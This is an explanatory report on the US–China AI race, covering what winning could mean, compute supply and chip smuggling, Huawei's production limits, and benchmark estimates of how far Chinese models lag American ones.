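# What winning an AI race would mean, and whether computing power, capability or safety decides it

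## What is the AI race and who is in it?

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build, sell and use advanced artificial intelligence. Most people who use the phrase mean the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a Brookings Institution podcast discussion, the China scholar Ryan Hass notes that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its drive for more energy production and fewer rules on AI companies. People who talk of a race disagree about what puts one side ahead and about what either side would have to do to win.

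### The contestants

In the United States, a handful of companies build the strongest models. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security analysts Kahl and Mitre name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, known to the public mainly for their chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). Both countries also have chip designers, the most important being Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China.

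The companies also compete with others in their own country. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said on its podcast that American labs are racing one another to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Chan says this ambition drives their spending, and he cites estimates that it will reach a trillion dollars or more for American data centres and computing equipment in 2027.

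Neither government builds the leading models itself. The US government acts mainly through export controls (rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so), permits for data centres and power plants, and its own purchases, including military ones. The Chinese government publishes national plans and is backing an attempt to reproduce almost the whole global chip supply chain in China. R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser in the Obama White House, guessed on the same podcast, without giving figures, that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon exceeds what the Chinese state can currently spend on AI.

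Other countries take part as suppliers and customers. Only the Netherlands produces extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea hold other essential parts of the supply chain. According to Edelman, European officials worry that an American company could cut them off and that Chinese technology might carry security risks they cannot detect.

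### Models, chips and the AI stack

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of text, code and images, and a program adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Using the trained model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. One short answer takes little computation, but serving millions of users takes a great deal, as does running AI agents, which may work on a single task for hours.

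Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Training and running models place different demands on a country that is short of compute. A lab might gather enough chips to train one strong model but have too few to offer it to many customers at once.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models in existence at a given time. As models improve, a developer that stops improving its own falls behind the frontier. Analysts usually express the distance as a lag, the number of months between the leader's models reaching a level of capability and a follower's models matching it. One way to shorten the lag is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

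Developers also differ in what they share. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, by subscription or by the amount of use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and adapt it. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. Many developers of open-weight models keep the training data and much of the method to themselves, so both the recipe comparison and the more common label, "open source", overstate what they share. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that this has helped them gain users around the world, including in the United States, even though they generally trail the best American models.

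The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on: chips, data centres, models and applications. A country can lead in one layer and trail in another. Chan expects American companies to stay ahead in software and research on new methods, but expects China to progress faster on robots and autonomous vehicles because its factories both make the components and buy the machines. Every layer depends on electricity. According to Edelman, China has more spare grid capacity than the United States and is adding more, while new American power plants face long delays in connecting to the grid.

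### From China's 2017 plan to the summits of 2026

Accounts of the rivalry often start in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a development plan for AI. The plan called for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. From then on, American policy focused on denying China computing power.

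In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach with its o1 model in September 2024 but had disclosed little about how it was done. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) emphasize the four-month gap between the two releases. They argue that once o1 had shown that the approach worked, other labs knew where to direct their efforts, so a leader that speeds up can also speed up its followers.

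The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, the president said at an event to mark the plan that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model then available. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. They contain 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so in practice only an organisation with a cluster of servers can run the model. Chan says many people in Washington had believed that the gap between the United States and China was wider.

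Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that this was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a fourth meeting is likely in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

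CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed at their September meeting to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes because he thinks "artificial" means fake. Administration statements since then may therefore use "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. Researchers use the term much more narrowly, for AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and one of the definitions of winning depends on that narrower sense.

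### What decides the race and what would end it

The first dispute is about what puts a country ahead. If compute decides it, the country with more and better chips will have the better models, and a government that can withhold chips can hold its rival back. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes part of this case, arguing that chip restrictions limit China's ability to train the most advanced models independently. But distillation helps China catch up, and the paper puts the American lead at only months.

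Others hold that chips matter less than what a lab can do with them. A developer with better methods gets more capability from the same amount of compute, which is called algorithmic efficiency, and methods spread between countries more easily than chip factories do. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead rested on compute until OpenAI's o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. They probably separate compute and algorithms too sharply, since a model that reasons at length uses more compute for every answer. Chan took a middle position on the Brookings Institution podcast. He thinks export controls are slowing Chinese training now, but have also pushed Chinese labs to make their models more efficient and Chinese industry to make its own chips.

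Being good at turning chips into models includes being able to make those models safe. If a developer can build a powerful system but cannot get it to do what its users intend, the system is of doubtful value and possibly dangerous. Arbel and Tokson therefore want American leadership to rest on AI that is reliable and safe as well as capable.

The second dispute is over what counts as winning, which the most official text on the subject does little to settle. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The next sentence says that whoever builds the biggest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits." It groups these three benefits together without identifying which would decide the race, yet different countries could easily lead in each. For example,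 Chinese open-weight models might become the standard choice of software developers worldwide while the American armed forces kept the better military systems, and the sentence gives no way of telling who would then have won. The corresponding sentence on the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page uses "security" instead of "military", which makes the third benefit even vaguer.

The rest of the plan adds more aims. America must have the world's most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It should also export the whole AI stack to its allies, speed up adoption at home and in the Department of Defense, and invest in research on how to understand and control AI systems. A government can reasonably want all of this, but a race needs an agreed point at which somebody has won, and these aims don't set one.

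The plan's own comparison is with the space race, which the United States, it says, won. Even that contest had more than one possible finish line: as Axios recalls, the Soviet Union was first to put a person in space and the United States was first to put one on the Moon. For AI there is no agreed equivalent of either. Participants in the debate have at least five outcomes in mind:

1. Market share: a country wins when most of the world uses its chips, models and applications, and David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, set the mark at 80 percent.
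2. Wide use: a country wins when its own businesses, public services and factories get more out of AI than its rival's do, whoever built the best model.
3. Military advantage: a country wins when AI gives its armed forces and intelligence agencies an edge that its rival cannot offset.
4. Superintelligence first: a country wins when its developers are the first to build AI far beyond human ability, because that lead would be permanent.
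5. Controllable AI: a country wins only if the advanced AI it arrives at is AI that people can control.

These correspond closely to the five races that Kahl and Mitre distinguish, though they treat safety as a "race to the bottom" that both countries should avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the sprint to AGI and a weaker position in the other races. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise contrasts the sprint to AGI, which it says dominates thinking in national security circles, with a marathon to spread AI through the economy. The fourth definition has the most dramatic consequences. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the resulting strategy as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips to China, and questions its premises.

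Some specialists would drop the race metaphor. Chan says that it oversimplifies a complicated relationship. Edelman thinks that American politicians use it largely to justify policies after the fact, and that the idea has deeper political and economic roots in China. Arbel and Tokson argue that military competition in AI can end only if one side conquers or permanently disables the other. Their argument counts against the idea of a final military victory, but less so against the second definition, since a country can draw large and lasting benefits from AI even if no one crosses a finish line.

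People who agree on what decides the race may still disagree on what winning it means. Two officials may both believe that compute determines who has the best models, yet disagree about whether Nvidia should sell chips to a Chinese company. An official who measures winning by market share would see the sale as extending the reach of American technology, while one who expects that whoever builds superintelligence first will win would see it as giving a rival the means to build it.

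Figures for the American lead have the same limitation. CBS News reports that after the September summit Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", while CSIS estimated a lead of months. Both estimate how far Chinese technology trails American technology. Even an exact figure would not show whose AI more people use, whose armed forces gain most from it, or whether either country can keep its most powerful systems under control.

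## How much does the supply of computing power decide?

The argument that compute decides the race starts from the past decade, when developers generally got better models by training them with more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that collects data on AI, applies this lesson to the current rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. A developer that far behind can save compute by inventing better methods, copying other people's or training on a stronger model's outputs. But the richer company can invent and copy too, and it has more chips to test new ideas on. Epoch AI concludes that these savings probably shrink a tenfold disadvantage without removing it, and that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.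 Still, the largest training run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

### What developers do with their chips

The most familiar use of compute is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and perhaps three months. A developer with more chips can train a larger model, use more data or finish sooner.

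However, labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Researchers test a change on a small model and then on larger ones to see whether it still helps at scale. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which are short of chips, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A country that had only enough chips for one very large run would still have trouble working out what to train.

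Developers also need chips to serve customers, whose fees help pay for the next model. They can use AI agents in their own research too, and a company with more chips can run more copies of a better model. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were noticeable at most, but expected larger ones within a few years. The gap in capability could then grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

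Users are the first to notice a chip shortage. Within days of releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot had to acknowledge that the model was painfully slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Developers can partly get around the shortage by publishing a model's weights, which lets companies elsewhere that own Nvidia chips run it for the developer's users, though those companies usually collect the fees.

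The effect on the next generation of models takes longer to appear, Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence but means AI in general. He expects American efforts against distillation to slow Chinese labs' updates to existing models, and the loss of rented chips to hurt the large pretraining runs behind their flagship releases. Companies that build applications have felt little effect so far. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips. A chip shortage therefore harms a country's effort to build the strongest model much more than its effort to get its businesses to use AI widely.

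### How much compute each country has

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip that does twice as many arithmetic operations per second counts as two H100s. This unit reflects a chip's usefulness for training better than its usefulness for serving users. For example, Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with earlier export controls, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests because its memory is so fast.

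The widest count, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and production data. It puts the American share of AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips China makes itself. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that restates Epoch AI's yearly figures, gives 60 to 63 percent for 2022 to 2024, 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. Recent shares matter more than old ones because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of new computing capacity sold doubles every nine months.

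Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute are higher when they count access rather than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. The two estimates are compatible, because smuggled chips add roughly 3 percent of the world's compute and rented chips roughly 5 percent, bringing the total to about 13 percent.

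All these estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total. A companion ChinaTalk article worked from the computing that Chinese chips must be doing and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second method assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. The article considers anything from 10 to 30 percent reasonable, which puts the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds because they can count only verified systems.

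National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any one lab can use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, so most American chips were used for something other than building or running those companies' models. Chinese labs also have to share their country's chips with other users. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

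### Why Huawei is so far behind Nvidia

China's long-term answer is to make its own chips, mostly through Huawei. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6 percent. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is rated at about a seventh of the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these shortfalls leave Huawei with about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

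Earlier estimates agree fairly well. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared whole countries and estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. Broadcom, another American supplier, provides Google's TPU chips. It shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

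Huawei's tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. China's own memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will contain a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, and Huawei has designed them for the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed.

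Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia could make close to 100 million. The forecast that Huawei's share could fall to about 1 percent comes from this estimate. In this scenario, production using Chinese HBM would grow several times over between 2026 and 2028, but that growth would only replace what Huawei now makes with other kinds of memory, while Nvidia's output quadrupled.

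The figure may still be too low, because it leaves out chips with the slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Epoch AI finds no plan in Huawei's roadmap to make more of them but acknowledges that a severe shortage could change that. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese factories in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

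Even with a better supply of memory, China's chip production would face a second limit in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese equivalents before 2030. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest processors, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its densest process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

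Huawei can compensate by using more silicon in each chip, but this lowers the yield, the proportion of chips that work. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. This is probably why the Ascend 950 has two processor pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor had two of about 665. Packing more pieces together also causes failures, and a faulty package wastes everything in it.

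Huawei does better at connecting chips. It plans to sell systems that link 8,192 of them, while the equivalent Nvidia system links 72. Their performance depends on software that is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### How Chinese developers get chips

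Chinese developers have had four ways of getting compute. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 how much each had contributed:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Diverted (smuggled) chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

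Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the first figure. Some of the chips counted as domestic contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found a processor made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. It is also unclear how good Chinese hardware is for training. The food-delivery company Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

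Legal imports consist mostly of Nvidia chips that China bought before a series of American rules, the last of which stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200, but SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reported in May 2026 that Beijing had yet to approve the purchases, as officials debated whether to rely on foreign chips or concentrate on domestic production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) links the stalled shipments to growth in Huawei's AI chip revenue, which the company expects to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

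Nobody can directly count diverted chips, which are those that reach China in breach of American controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore combined two estimates. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, and scaled that figure up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

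American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Trade records also suggest large-scale diversion. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Renting was the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. A Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre and uses them over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. These examples suggest that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large-scale training, which ChinaTalk had doubted.

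Moonshot does so too, and its case is the best available evidence of the effect of losing this route. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals of advanced American chips to Chinese companies. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. The report's source, an unnamed person who knows the company's operations, said that chips available inside China could not make up the shortfall, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

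If Moonshot released a major model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its typical lag behind the frontier would grow by about three months if each release still came as close to the frontier as before, and by more if the company also had to train smaller models.

This forecast may not generalise. It describes a complete loss of rented compute, whereas the new rule allows for licences and Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe. Moonshot and Alibaba also depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware, according to Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who spoke to VOA. And Chinese developers have problems besides chips. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American companies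 had become better at blocking distillation.

Whether Huawei's chips can replace rented Nvidia ones should become clearer in 2027. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems for its processors, and Triolo says the test will be whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western levels of performance. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch to Huawei could eventually leave Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

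### Could electricity matter more than chips?

China has a large advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes the two countries as having opposite shortages. The latest capacity auction at PJM, the largest American grid operator, fell six gigawatts short of what the operator needs for reliable supply, the first such failure in its history. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecasts that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. The argument is that American companies' advantage in chips will stop mattering if they cannot power them.

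China certainly needs the extra electricity, because its chips use more for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but they suggest that Huawei's chips use around three times as much electricity as the world average for the same work.

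Cheap and plentiful power makes that affordable, but China still lacks the chips. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts if they used power at the same rate as Horinger's, a tiny fraction of what China adds to its grid in a year. Matching the computing power of Nvidia's entire 2026 output with hardware as inefficient as Huawei's would take about 48 gigawatts. China could probably find that much, even though much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which produce only part of the time. Horinger has only 7 percent of the estimated computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

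Power shortages in the United States have not yet reduced its share of new compute, which was higher in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier year. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found in May that chip production had come to limit how fast anyone could add AI compute. Electricity shortages may well get worse, but they would have to be extreme to put China ahead. The United States gets 78 percent of new compute and China less than 10 percent, so American operators would have to leave more than four-fifths of their new chips switched off before the two countries were level. They could put some of those chips in other countries long before that happened.

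The electricity argument is more persuasive for the 2030s. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when it might have its own advanced lithography machines and American power shortages might be worse. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. China would have to close most of that gap in chip production before its larger electricity supply could put it ahead.

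## Why are Chinese models only months behind with far less computing power?

American buyers have received about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese buyers since 2022, yet the best Chinese models usually match American ones within a year. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

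### How large is the gap?

These lags count the months since an American model first reached the newest Chinese model's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, also estimates how long Chinese models will need to match the best American model. The two measures can differ a lot. In July 2026 scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but the same trend lines implied that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, only after 11 months.

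The choice of test matters even more. The website Arena asks people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers, then turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford University's AI Index used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The top models were rated around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points, which is enough to win about 56 percent of votes.

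Arena's votes measure what people like in answers they can judge quickly. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of launch, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes as a first for a Chinese model. In Arena's web design section, it beat every American model. Voters can see at once whether a web page looks good, but not whether a program of several thousand lines has a security hole.

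Composite indices rank models by test scores instead of votes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its index from a set of tests, each with a fixed weight. When Kimi K3 came out, work by AI agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the total, so the index measured everyday usefulness better than general ability. It ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. Using this index, scaling01 calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch AI's index.

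Epoch AI lets the data determine how much each test counts. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so analysts can compare models that never took the same tests.

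The curve also explains why two models can look equal on one test and far apart on another. If a test is easy for both, both are on the flat top of the curve and score nearly the same, however different their capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found this pattern when it compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

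| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building software attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

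CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train on its questions. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were much newer than GPT-5.2.

An earlier CAISI report put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The study covers only hacking and related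 skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

### What the test of Kimi K3 found

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

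The second test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability.

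These wide gaps in scores may still reflect a lag of only a few months, because the leading models had just improved quickly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out three months later, too soon for a developer five or six months behind to have caught up with those jumps.

### The newest readings

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A month later, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed US models by only 3 percent on a different benchmark, LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash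 scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

Moonshot's Kimi models scored lower on the Artificial Analysis index in late November than in August because the tests had changed, not because the models had become worse. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the best Chinese model in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, which is 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The new tests give more weight to areas where Chinese models are weak, such as admitting when they do not know a fact. The August and November scores are therefore not comparable, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 both took the newer version.

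Estimates in months have been much steadier. Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, gives the same figure for China. That is probably the best current estimate for public models. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies get better at preventing distillation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people have kept describing China as catching up. Leaderboard positions and small percentages encourage that impression because one release can change them a great deal.

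Chinese laboratories are probably further behind American ones in the models they have built than in the models they have released. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimates in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai releases a model days after finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Lambert thinks this difference is probably the largest reason Chinese models stay close to the public frontier. If so, Chinese developers appear more successful partly because American companies are cautious about releases.

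### Better methods make old capabilities cheap

A developer following the leader can reach the same capability with less computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with about 3.3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, used about an eighth as many and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

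Improvement of this kind benefits everyone, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he says R1 contained real innovations but fitted an existing trend, in which the cost of a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. People who compared R1's price with that of American models from six months or a year earlier mistook the general trend for a Chinese advantage.

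Chinese developers may have better methods than American ones, and there are reasons to think that a scarcity of computing power makes them inventive. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs to handle long texts. It also devised a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards its successes. A developer with small training runs can also take a risk on an unusual method, because a failure wastes less computing power.

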